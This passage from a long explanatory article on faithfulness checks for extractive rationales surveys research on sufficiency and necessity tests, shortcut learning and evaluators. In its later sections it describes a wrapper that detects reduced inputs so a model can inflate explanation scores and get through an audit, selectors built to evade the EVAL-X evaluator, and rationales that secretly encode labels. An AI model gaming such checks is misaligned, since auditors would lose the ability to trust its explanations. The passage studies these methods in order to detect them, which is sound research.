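Lost context caused some of the errors. The model labelled a favourable review of *Primary Colors* as negative because of the fragment "so really it's scary". A mistake in splitting the text had separated this fragment from the remark it completes, about the film's "provocative documentation of something".

Single sentences may still be sufficient for film reviews, despite the Movies result. In the negative review, the sentence that begins "but the film ultimately fails" would very probably lead an ordinary classifier to predict "negative", but it is hard to find without knowing the overall verdict. A predict-select-verify system labels the full review before it searches, so it can pass over the praise, just as it rejected sentence 4 of the Fenwell page.

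### Answering "False" from one sentence

The MultiRC result is harder to explain. The dataset's questions are supposed to need more than one sentence, yet a classifier given one sentence scored within a point of BERT given the whole passage.

This is partly because a model can get the "False" answers right without finding any evidence. All the proposed answers to a question, true or false, share the same gold rationale. When the best single-sentence model correctly output "True", 79.4 percent of its chosen sentences were in the gold rationale, compared with 36.2 percent when it correctly output "False". For example, one question was about what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and the proposed answer was "reading". The model correctly output "False", but the sentence it chose, "Max and Mary would go on all sorts of adventures together", is irrelevant to the question.

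To check whether their own design caused this, Glockner and colleagues tested the best full-text BERT classifier on validation passages with the gold rationales deleted. It still labelled 81.8 percent of the false answers correctly, but only 28.4 percent of the true ones. Because it output "False" for most answers of both kinds without the evidence, almost any sentence could pass a verify step for "False".

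True answers often share words with the evidence. Positive predictions depended mostly on how many words of the proposed answer also appeared in the chosen sentence. This can mislead the model. For example, when the question was where Jenny and her friends fell asleep and the proposed answer was "in the water", the model without gold rationales chose a sentence in which they "went to the water" and wrongly output "True".

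Glockner and colleagues then built a much simpler classifier that only counts shared words. It chooses the sentence with the highest value of

0.4 × (words shared with the question) + 1.0 × (words shared with the answer)

and predicts the label from the two counts for that sentence. Its macro F1 on the test items was 58.1, against 67.3 for full-text BERT.

Full-text BERT succeeded mainly on items that single-sentence models could also solve. Glockner and colleagues replaced the failed run with a new one, then sorted the 4,848 test items by how many of three single-sentence models had labelled them correctly.

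| Single-sentence models that were right | Items | Macro F1 of full-text BERT |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 |

Guessing would score higher than 11.8 on the last group, so both kinds of model must be making the same mistakes there, presumably because they respond to the same misleading clues. BERT had the whole passage but apparently seldom combined its sentences. A high pass rate for single sentences on MultiRC would therefore reflect BERT's shortcuts more than the questions themselves.

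Missing support sometimes justifies a "no". If a complete passage never mentions reading, "False" is a reasonable answer to the question about Mary, but a single sentence can't show that the rest of the passage doesn't mention it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction. In one example, models must decide whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, given a list of titles that don't contain it. The answer is no if the list is the conference's complete index, but unknown if it contains only the top 20 search results.

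With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly gave a definite "no" on 37.2 percent of the incomplete cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40.8 percent and Gemma-4-12B on 76.0 percent. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered these figures to 27.9, 12.4 and 24.8 percent. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. So newer models also tend to treat part of the evidence as all of it. A verify step makes this mistake more likely when it reduces a passage to one sentence and the label is "False".

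### Evidence spread over several sentences

Some claims need evidence from more than one sentence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Establishing this requires three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last shares only the country with the claim, so a selector that scores passages separately is unlikely to choose it.

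Glockner and colleagues also built a version that could choose up to two sentences. Running BERT on every possible pair would have taken too much memory, so they ran it on each sentence separately and merged the two lists of numbers by keeping the larger number at each position. BERT therefore never received the two sentences together. This matters for a MultiRC question about what we see when we see lightning, where the evidence is "Eventually the electrons are discharged" followed by "This is what we see as lightning", and "This" has no meaning without the first sentence.

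When trained without gold rationales, the version that could choose up to two sentences chose only one for 99 percent of the MultiRC items. When trained with them, it chose two for about half the items but often didn't need both. Glockner and colleagues looked at items where the supervised model had chosen the same sentence as the unsupervised one and added another, and had the supervised model predict from each sentence alone. When the pair had led to "True", the shared sentence gave the same label 96.8 percent of the time and the added one only 51.3 percent. The model had apparently learned to add sentences because annotators had marked them. Such rationales agree better with human annotations but describe the prediction less accurately. A search for a minimal rationale would have dropped many of the added sentences.

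*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) compared scoring passages separately with scoring them together. It used questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and sometimes removed one of those facts. A classifier had to decide whether the remaining passages supported an answer, refuted it or were insufficient. Scoring each passage separately and taking the highest score for each label gave a macro F1 of 0.59, while a model that received all the passages together reached 0.89.

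Separate scoring isn't necessarily the problem, though. Qiu and colleagues also fed the separate scores into a small classifier that used how the passages disagreed and how much of the answer they covered. This classifier reached 0.90, or 0.84 without a retrieval score that partly reflected how the benchmark was built. A predict-select-verify system can avoid the problem by giving the predictor all the selected sentences at once, as long as the search tests combinations and doesn't discard a sentence like the one about Alder because it is useless alone.

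### When the claim gives the answer away

A fact-checker still receives the claim in a re-run. If the wording of the claim is enough for the predictor, every sentence will pass.

FEVER claims often contain such clues. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It was right 61.7 percent of the time on three labels, compared with 33.3 percent for always choosing one label. The annotators had often made a true claim false by adding a negation. In the training data, 83 percent of claims with "did not" and 90 percent of those with "yet to" were labeled "refuted". In a version of FEVER with only supported and refuted claims, RoBERTa was right 79.1 percent of the time from the claim alone and 92.2 percent with an evidence sentence, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020).

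Schuster and colleagues built a test in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. They took a claim and its evidence, such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence describing him as English, and wrote a second pair with "American" in place of "English". Each pair's evidence supports its own claim and refutes the other pair's. Every claim therefore appears once with each label, so a classifier that ignores the evidence can only guess. BERT's accuracy was 86.2 percent on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3 percent on the new pairs, where guessing gives 50.

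Glockner and colleagues' model could choose the claim without any sentence, but on FEVER it rarely did. Even when it chose a sentence, it evidently still used the wording of the claim. On the symmetric test, its macro F1 was 65.1, about the same as full-text BERT's 64.5 and far below the 90.1 it reached on ordinary FEVER. Training with gold rationales raised that score only to 67.8.

The scores of the unselected sentences fit this explanation, since without gold rationales many of them were nearly as high as the chosen sentence's score. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the chosen sentence may not have been essential to the label. A developer can check for this by running the predictor on the claim alone before accepting a sentence, which applies Carter and colleagues' rule about masked inputs to fact-checking. If the claim alone gives the same label with similar confidence, the sentence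 adds little.

### Omissions that fact-checkers miss

In a verify step, an unchanged label counts as a sign of sufficiency. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, tested how well this agrees with human judgement. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on the fact-checking datasets FEVER, HoVer (whose claims need sentences from several Wikipedia articles) and VitaminC (whose claims come from edits to Wikipedia). FEVER and VitaminC have a separate "not enough information" label, which HoVer combines with "refuted".

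Atanasova and colleagues took items that all three models had labelled correctly and removed either a whole sentence of the evidence or a part that a sentence can lose and still be grammatical, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause. Annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. For 1,000 of the altered texts, all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient. The annotators disagreed with the models on 430 of these. The table shows where those 430 cases came from.

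| Removed | Dataset | Evidence insufficient according to annotators, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | HoVer | 156 |
| Whole sentence | FEVER | 119 |
| Part of a sentence | HoVer | 55 |
| Part of a sentence | FEVER | 51 |
| Part of a sentence | VitaminC | 49 |

These numbers cover only texts that all three models accepted, so they don't show how often models miss an omission in general. But a verify step tests for acceptance, and here the models often accepted evidence that people found insufficient. Their rejections were much more reliable. When all three models treated the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases.

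The models noticed 63 percent of the cases in which the evidence lacked a necessary date, but only 21 percent of those in which it lacked an adverbial modifier. For example, evidence for the claim that someone heavily revised a screenplay might be missing the word "heavily".

Removing parts of a sentence also helps show which details the predictor used, which a whole-sentence rationale doesn't show. A developer can test whether the Fenwell predictor used the date in sentence 2 by running it on "The first cars drove over it." If the label is still "supported", the predictor didn't need the date, even though a person would.

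Atanasova and colleagues found several reasons why models failed to detect omissions from the evidence. When BERT was given only the claim, it still treated the evidence as sufficient for 36 percent of the altered HoVer items. On FEVER and VitaminC, the figure was below 4 percent for every model. Some models may also have relied on facts learned in their initial training.

Atanasova and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the models with texts that had omissions. They added a text only if two other models agreed that something necessary was missing, and labelled it "not enough information" (or "not supported" in HoVer). BERT's macro F1 on the annotated omissions rose from 59.5 to 67.2 on FEVER and from 58.2 to 75.0 on HoVer, and its scores on the ordinary test sets rose slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, by contrast, keep the original label even when the evidence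 is gone. For a task that has a label for insufficient evidence, the relabelled omissions seem to prepare the predictor better for a verify step, because they teach it to reject a fragment that lacks the evidence.

How developers create the insufficient examples matters a lot. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, to check scientific claims. In one version, every training example of "not enough information" had a fixed marker in place of evidence. The model recognised the marker perfectly, but it recognised none of 54 passages that people had judged related to the claim but insufficient. After training on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence, it recognised 91.5 percent of them.

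Language models can acquire the same weakness. Before any such training, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3 percent of the 54 passages, partly because it used the label too often. Training with the marker alone cut this to 1.1 percent, and training with the mixture gave 85.6 percent. A predictor can handle empty input well and still accept a sentence that is merely on topic.

In other settings too, language models seem to have trouble noticing that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify text removed from a document, and they did poorly, especially when little was missing. They did much better when placeholders marked the gaps, which is a reason to mark the removed sentences in a re-run instead of closing the gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes for omissions.

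Adding a label for insufficient evidence creates a risk that a system will use it when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, using small collections of passages in which the evidence was easy to find. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted, and it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave no definite verdict. In the other 18, it did, but automatic consistency rules overturned the verdict.

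One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model received a sentence stating that the holiday honours them and correctly reasoned in writing that the claim was refuted, but then gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the answer to "not enough information". In a re-run, an error like this would make a sufficient sentence fail the check, so a failed check with such a system may be due to an error in the verdict stage rather than a problem with the rationale.

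## What a passed check does not show

The Fenwell predictor outputs "supported" both for the whole page and for sentence 2 alone. This does not show that it labelled the page "supported" because of sentence 2. The second output shows only how the predictor labels sentence 2 by itself, and the other four sentences were also present when it labelled the page. The check can pass even though the causal claim is false if the evidence is redundant, if the predictor has a default label, or if it uses sentences in combination.

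### Redundant evidence

Sentence 2 passes the check, but so does the rest of the page. Without sentence 2, the predictor's confidence in "supported" is still 0.525. Passing therefore doesn't show that a text is the reason for the label, because sentence 2 and the rest of the page can't both be the reason.

In film reviews, the rationale and the remaining text often both pass the check. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on the Movies reviews and took the top-scoring tenth of each review's words as the rationale. BERT's average confidence in its original label was 85.8 percent on the rationales and 77.7 percent on the remaining text. With two labels, confidence in the original label falls below 50 percent whenever the prediction flips, so these averages require at least 71 percent of the rationales and 55 percent of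 the remaining texts to have kept the original label. Both must therefore have passed for more than a quarter of the reviews, and the real share is probably higher.

Medical reports show a similar pattern. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* compared classifiers trained only on the passages that people had marked as evidence, about 4 percent of the text, with classifiers trained only on the rest. The classifiers trained on the rest did far better.

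Formal theories of causation distinguish what is enough for an outcome from what causes it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) uses definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which an actual cause is, roughly, something that would have changed the outcome if it had been different while certain other facts stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, factor A is neither a cause of the outcome nor part of one, because another factor, B, is already a cause. Even a "sufficient cause" must share at least one element with an actual cause, and re-running the classifier on the rationale alone can't test for that.

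### A default label

Suppose the page contained only sentences 1, 4 and 5, about the river, the new deck and the ferry. The predictor's total would be −1.4, so it would output "refuted" with a confidence of 0.802. The river sentence alone passes the check, but so would an empty page. The ferry sentence alone also passes, with a confidence of 0.574, although it counts slightly against "refuted".

In the extreme case, a predictor outputs "refuted" for every input, so every rationale passes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (2025) calls a measure of faithfulness *α-gameable* if some model can score α even though what its explanations mention is statistically unrelated to what affects its output. The pass rate of a verify step is gameable up to 100 percent. Carter and colleagues first run the predictor on an empty input, which catches a predictor that always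 outputs "refuted".

### A combination that the rationale lacks

A second predictor has the same bias, but some sentences matter to it only in combination. Sentence 2, about the first cars, adds nothing when sentence 4, which mentions the new deck, is present. Sentences 3 and 5 add an extra 2.0 when they occur together, because the bridge on the 1941 postcard must be this one if people used a ferry before it was built. The total for the full page is −0.5 + 1.5 − 1.1 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.1, the same as before. The table gives each predictor's confidence in "supported".

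| Input | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Full page | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Sentence 2 alone | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Full page without sentence 2 | 0.525 | 0.891 |

A verify step produces only the first two rows, where the two predictors match. But sentence 2 contributed more than any other sentence to the first predictor's answer and nothing to the second's.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, built short reviews that work this way, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other reviews, the last sentence is an instruction to swap the two adjectives, so a reader needs that sentence to know which adjective describes the film. The researchers asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment and for all the words behind its choice. For more than 70 percent of the reviews, it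 returned the adjective that described the film and left out the last sentence. An ordinary sentiment classifier would very probably output "negative" for "hollow" alone, so the word would pass the check even though the sentence needed to tell which adjective applies is missing.

### What support without cause is good for

Jacovi and Goldberg can reply to these examples that they claimed only that the marked text supports the decision. This answers the redundancy and combination cases, since sentence 2 alone does lead both predictors to "supported". But even this weaker claim is false in the default-label case, because the sentence about the river doesn't support "refuted" in any ordinary sense.

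Of the three uses that Jacovi and Goldberg list, advice depends least on how the predictor used the extracted sentence. Someone who wants to know when the bridge opened can read sentence 2 and judge it. If the sentence is accurate and about the right bridge, it answers the question. But a sensible sentence is not a reason to trust the predictor on a page the reader can't judge.

Support is also useful for debugging. If "Iran" alone leads a review classifier to predict "negative", the developer has found a fault worth repairing, but the repair may not correct the error that prompted the search. For example, a developer who retrained the first Fenwell predictor to ignore sentence 2 would still get "supported" for the page.

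Sufficiency is too weak a guarantee for a user who wants to dispute a label, because the label may not depend on the marked sentence. Suppose a user proves that the cars in sentence 2 drove over a different bridge. The label would have been the same without sentence 2, so the operator can mark sentence 3 instead, and the dispute starts again. An operator who knows several sufficient passages can also choose the one that is hardest to contest.

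The law sometimes requires more than a sufficient reason. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires a lender to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" and to include every principal reason. Suppose a low income and a short credit history would each be enough for a refusal. A notice that named only the income would pass a sufficiency check, but an applicant who then found a better-paid job would still be refused. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that an unfaithful notice could give an innocuous reason when the real basis was a protected characteristic. If the innocuous reason would also have been enough for a refusal, the notice would pass the check.

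### Adding a necessity test

The obvious fix is to also run the predictor on the sentences outside the rationale, and to accept the rationale only if the label changes. Sentence 2 fails this second test. Of the 32 possible selections from the Fenwell page, 10 pass both tests for the first predictor, and two of those are minimal.

| Rationale | Confidence on the rationale | Confidence on the complement |
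|---|---|---|
| Sentences 2 and 3 | 0.953 | 0.198 |
| Sentences 2 and 5 | 0.846 | 0.475 |

The pair with the ferry sentence is surprising because sentence 5 adds only 0.2 to the total. But once sentence 2 is removed, the page is so close to the decision boundary that losing another 0.2 changes the label. The accepted rationale therefore omits the postcard, which adds 1.5 and would have been sufficient alone. Selecting for high comprehensiveness, which requires a large fall in confidence, would favour sentences 2 and 3.

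A necessity test is also unreliable when the predictor has a default label. On the page with only sentences 1, 4 and 5, the predictor still outputs "refuted" after every sentence is removed, so no rationale can pass, not even sentence 4, which does count towards the label. Like the rationale, the complement is a reduced input, so anything that can distort the re-run on the rationale can distort the run on the complement.

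Deleting sentences cannot always show which ones a predictor used. Suppose a third predictor checks for the postcard first, checks for the cars only if the postcard is missing, and gives the same label whichever it finds. On the full page it uses sentence 3 and never reaches sentence 2. Removing either sentence changes nothing and removing both changes the label, so the pair passes both tests even though sentence 2 played no part. A predictor that checked for the cars first would give identical outputs for every selection, so only examining the computation itself could distinguish the two.

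A common fallback in philosophy and law is to count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The minimal rationales that SIS returns are sets of this kind, and sentences 2 and 3 each count as causes under this test. This is correct for the first predictor, which used both sentences, but not for the third, which used only the postcard.

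### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Researchers have also tried to measure sufficiency and necessity, most simply by counting. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes P(y | x) as a measure of how sufficient x is for y, and P(x | y) as a measure of how necessary it is. These frequencies describe which words and labels occur together, while the causal versions, which go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describe what would happen to the label if something changed.

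*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapts Pearl's definitions to rationales. For a fixed text, let y be the label, z the selection, and Y(Z = z) the label that would result from selecting z.

- The *probability of sufficiency* is P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y). It covers cases with a different selection and a different label, and is the chance that switching to z would produce y.
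- The *probability of necessity* is P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y). It covers cases with this selection and this label, and is the chance that giving up z would lose y.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y, Y(Z = z) = y), the chance that both would happen.

Nobody can observe what would have happened under another selection, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the combined probability one word at a time. They run the predictor on the rationale r, remove word j, run it again, and take

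scoreⱼ = max(0, p(r) − p(r without j))

The score for the whole rationale is the geometric mean over its words. The plain difference equals the combined probability only under certain assumptions, including that a wrong change to the selection can never correct the label. Without that assumption, the formula gives a lower bound.

When the score is applied to sentences instead of words, sentence 2 alone scores 0.818 − 0.378 = 0.440 for the first Fenwell predictor. In the rationale of sentences 2 and 3, removing sentence 2 lowers the result by 0.222 and removing sentence 3 lowers it by 0.135, for a geometric mean of 0.173. Sentence 2 alone therefore scores higher, even though it has just failed the necessity test. This happens because every comparison is made within the rationale and the predictor never receives the complement. A high score shows that the rationale contains no unnecessary words,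 but it doesn't show that the prediction depended on the rationale. Longer rationales also tend to score lower, as Zhang and colleagues found on beer reviews. They recommend comparing systems only at equal rationale lengths.

Zhang and colleagues built their method for a different problem, which is keeping the selector from choosing words that merely accompany the real evidence. Their system selects words before it predicts, so the selected words cause the prediction by design. To test the method, they added a comma or full stop to the start of each training review, chosen to match the review's label 80 percent of the time. The system of Lei and colleagues selected 97.4 percent of the added marks in reviews of aroma and 55.7 percent in reviews of palate. Zhang and colleagues' system, with the causal score in its training loss, selected 37.9 and 3.0 percent. On the original aroma reviews,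 its F1 against human rationales was 39.0, compared with 30.1 without the causal score.

Pearl's probabilities do not settle the case of the postcard and the cars either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example about loan applicants. The bank never evaluated Alice's credit, yet the probability of necessity is 0.18 for her credit and only 0.045 for her gender. The calculation is based on what would follow from a change and does not account for which steps the bank carried out.

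### A wrapper that recognises reduced inputs

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise both sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without improving any rationale. Their method works because rationales and complements are easy to tell from complete texts.

1. They take an existing predictor and selector, and collect every training text together with its rationale and its complement.
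2. They train a second BERT model, the *case detector*, to recognise whether an input is a complete text, a rationale for a particular label, or a complement for a particular label.
3. They wrap the predictor in a rule. Complete texts go to the original predictor. If the detector recognises a rationale for label y, the wrapper outputs y with a confidence of 1. If it recognises a complement for y, the wrapper gives y a confidence of 0.

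Users who submit ordinary texts get the same labels and rationales as before. The table shows the effect on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so the table shows their figures converted back to ERASER's gap, where lower is better.

| Words selected by | Gap, original | Gap, wrapped | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped |
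|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Gradients | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The predictor's F1 was 58.4 throughout. If c is a model's confidence on the full text, its comprehensiveness can't exceed c and its gap can't be below −(1 − c), so comprehensiveness minus the gap can't exceed 1. With LIME, the wrapped predictor nearly reached that limit.

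On Movies, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average but sufficiency rose by only 0.05, since BERT's confidence on the rationales was already high. Nearly all of that 0.05 comes from randomly selected words. The paper lists identical scores for these words on Movies and BoolQ, probably because of a copying error. The disguise was also imperfect on MultiRC and FEVER, where the detector misclassified some complete texts as fragments and F1 fell by up to 1.5 points.

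The high scores are not exactly false, since the wrapped model does output the label when it receives the rationale. But that response is no longer connected to how the model labels complete texts. A same-label check would pass whenever the detector worked, so a company could use such a wrapper to get through an audit. Training on reduced inputs helps against accidental distortions of this kind but not deliberate ones. An auditor would do better to choose the fragments with a selector that the company hasn't seen, since Hsia and colleagues had to train a new detector for every combination of predictor and selector.

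### An evaluator trained on random fragments

Another safeguard is to test the rationale on a separate model that has never trained alongside the selector and so can't have learned a code from it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) built such an evaluator, called EVAL-X, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained it to predict the correct label from inputs in which each feature had an even chance of being masked, then gave it the selector's rationales. If the system's own predictor does well on these rationales and EVAL-X does badly, the selector has probably encoded the label in its choice of features.

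Their clearest demonstration uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE each train a selector and predictor together. REAL-X is the researchers' own system, and its predictor trains on random fragments, as EVAL-X does. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

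When L2X selected a single pixel, its predictor still identified the right digit 96 percent of the time. Given the same pixel, EVAL-X did little better than guessing, so L2X must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is always enough for such a code if the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels. They also explain that retraining an evaluator on the rationales would be a mistake because it could learn the code too.

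Jacovi and Goldberg train their predictor on random highlights as well as full texts, which is similar to how EVAL-X is trained. Anything that gets past EVAL-X is therefore likely to get past their verify step.

Hsia and colleagues found two ways to get past it. Their first selector counts how often each word occurs in training reviews with each label. For a new review, it takes the predicted label and selects the words with the highest ratio of

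frequency in reviews with the predicted label / frequency in the other reviews

It uses nothing else about the predictor. The predictor's accuracy on Movies was 92.5 percent. EVAL-X reached 61.5 percent with one selected word, 83.7 percent with ten and 92.4 percent with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than 10 percent as a sign of encoding, so selecting ten words was enough to escape detection.

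The trick works because EVAL-X has learned from its fragments which words go with which label, and the selector picks those words. They are real evidence of the label in reviews generally. But if a review contains both "awful" and "wonderful", the selector picks whichever suits the label. It would pick the same words if the predictor had based that label on the review's length.

The second selector tries single words from the review until EVAL-X outputs the predicted label for one of them. When the selector has direct access to EVAL-X, EVAL-X's accuracy equals the predictor's. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of the evaluator and combined their votes. EVAL-X's accuracy was then 84.0 percent with one word and 80.0 percent with ten, compared with 89.0 and 92.5 percent for the system. Predict-select-verify normally does what Hsia and colleagues present as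 an exploit, except that its selector searches for a short passage on which the predictor, rather than EVAL-X, repeats the predicted label.

### Encoding as extra information in the choice

Puli and colleagues answered Hsia and colleagues with a precise definition. A rationale *encodes* if knowing that the selector chose these words reveals more about the label than the words do:

P(label | words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | words)

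A rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score provably never encodes. But a limit on rationale length can make that score unattainable, and then a rationale that encodes may score higher than one that doesn't.

Their example has three inputs, two signals and a switch, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the switch is 1, the label matches the first signal 90 percent of the time. When it is 0, the label matches the second signal 90 percent of the time. The selector may pass on only one input, and it always passes on the relevant signal. Taken alone, that signal matches the label 70 percent of the time, the average of 90 percent when it is relevant and 50 percent when it isn't. But when the selector has chosen it, it matches 90 percent of the time, because the choice reveals the value of the switch. EVAL-X still scores this selection higher, with an average log-likelihood of −0.44, than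 always passing on the switch, which encodes nothing and gets −0.69.

This selection would also pass a same-label check every time. The best prediction is the value of the relevant signal, whether it is made from all three inputs or from that signal alone. Confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 with the signal alone, but the label stays the same, and the user doesn't learn that there is a switch.

To detect such cases, Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for the extra information in the choice of rationale. With a large enough penalty, every rationale that encodes ranks below every one that doesn't, though errors in the learned estimates behind the score can make it wrong. They tested STRIPE-X on pictures in which the colour of one patch determines which of two animal photographs determines the label. REAL-X, limited to one patch, always selected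 that photograph and left out the colour.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) nevertheless lists REAL-X as free of such leakage. The disagreement seems to come from the limit on how many features REAL-X could select. In Jethani and colleagues' own tests, it could select as many as it needed, and it included the switch every time. Puli and colleagues allowed it only one feature.

Ellinson and colleagues trace leakage to the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces unselected features. A predictor trained with the selector can learn what a zero in a certain place means. Ellinson and colleagues replaced each unselected feature with a random value from the data and found no leakage in their experiments. The random values hide which features were left out, but they wouldn't stop a selector from choosing "awful" because the label is negative.

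### Whether Trojan explanations are impossible

A rationale can pass the check and still be uninformative or misleading, as Jacovi and Goldberg partly concede in their remark about the word "nice". They write that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors "are impossible" under their design, because the selector works towards a label that already exists. This is true only in the sense that the selector can't cause the decision.

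By Puli and colleagues' definition, with the predictor's outputs as the labels, accepted rationales will usually encode, meaning that their selection gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give. Suppose a predictor labels 80 percent of the reviews that contain "nice" as positive, and outputs "positive" for the word alone. The system can then accept "nice" only when the label is positive, so all of the reviews with "nice" as the rationale are labelled positive. This is less harmful than in a select-predict system, because the user already has the label and the choice of words can't change it. But a user who repeatedly sees "nice" beside "positive" may well overestimate how much the word counts.

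The known failures of select-predict systems fare differently under the check.

| Failure | Can it change the label? | Can it pass the check? |
|---|---|---|
| The positions of the marks encode the label | No | Only if the predictor responds to positions |
| An arbitrary word or punctuation mark stands for the label | No | Yes, if the predictor gives that label for it alone |
| The absence of evidence stands for the label | No | Yes, if it is the predictor's default |
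| The marked word hides the real basis of the decision | No | Yes |

Separate training on random highlights makes it unlikely that the positions of the highlighted text encode the label. It also removes the incentive to encode the label in arbitrary words or punctuation, but even without such a code, a search can still find a full stop that happens to produce the right label.

The last row is the most serious, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example shows. In their select-predict system, the selector classified a review as negative because of "Iran" and passed "disappointed" to the predictor. Under predict-select-verify, the predictor itself can label the full review negative because of "Iran". If a selector that imitates human annotators then proposes "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative" for that word alone, the system accepts it. The selector did not influence the prediction, but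 the user sees the same misleading word, and a developer who trusts it will again fix the wrong fault.

A large sufficiency gap might be a warning if "disappointed" is much weaker evidence than the full review. Running the predictor without "disappointed" would be more informative, because the label would still be "negative". Neither test would identify "Iran" unless someone proposed it as a candidate, and a selector trained to choose what people would choose is unlikely to propose it.

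## Checking sentences quoted by large language models

A large language model can follow written instructions, so it needs no separate selector. A user can ask it to give a label and the sentences that support it in one reply.

1. The model receives the claim and the full text, and outputs a label.
2. It quotes the sentences that support the label.
3. In a new conversation, the model receives the claim and only the quoted sentences. The quotation passes if the label is the same.

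On the Fenwell page, the model might reply "supported" and quote sentence 2. The third step gives the model the claim and sentence 2, without the rest of the page or its own first reply.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. A quotation can therefore influence the label only if the model writes the quotation first, and even then the rest of the page may also influence the label.

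Unlike a trained classifier, a large language model may quote a sentence inexactly, give different answers from one run to the next, or answer from what it learned in training rather than from the evidence. It can also reply that the evidence is insufficient.

### Inexact quotations

A selector marks words that are already in the text, whereas a language model writes the quotation out again and may change it. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote evidence from documents in five datasets. They counted a reply as a failure when none of its quotations matched the document exactly. On three datasets, both models failed less than 5 percent of the time. On long scientific articles, the GPT-4 Turbo version failed 40 percent of the time and Gemini 25 percent.

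Newer models still differ a lot in how accurately they quote. On veterinary questions, *VetScore* (2026) found that 93 percent of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their source exactly, but only 42 percent of those from Mistral Small 4 did. Most mismatches were accurate paraphrases or differences in formatting, but Mistral Small 4 fabricated all or part of more than 14 percent of its excerpts.

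An invented quotation is likely to pass the re-run. If the model quotes a sentence that isn't on the page, such as "The Fenwell Bridge opened in 1936", it will probably still output "supported" when it receives that sentence alone. Before the re-run, a program therefore has to check that each quotation appears in the text.

Having the model return sentence numbers instead of quotations avoids the problem. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system that checks generated claims against their sources. A program numbers the source sentences, and the model returns only the numbers of those it selects. The program discards any number that doesn't exist and uses the rest to copy sentences from the source, so the model can't invent one.

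Metropolitansky and Larson have the model reach its verdict from the whole source passage, or from a summary if the selected sentence came from an intermediate text. They do this because pronouns can make a lone sentence ambiguous. The added context helps the model reach the right verdict, but it means the method doesn't test whether the selected sentence is sufficient.

An exact quotation can still be poor evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had a language model judge whether exact quotations supported the clinical claims they accompanied. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 36.2 percent of the claims from GPT-4.1 mini and 79.0 percent of those from GPT-5 mini. By a lenient standard, they supported 87.4 and 99.8 percent.

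### A new conversation and repeated runs

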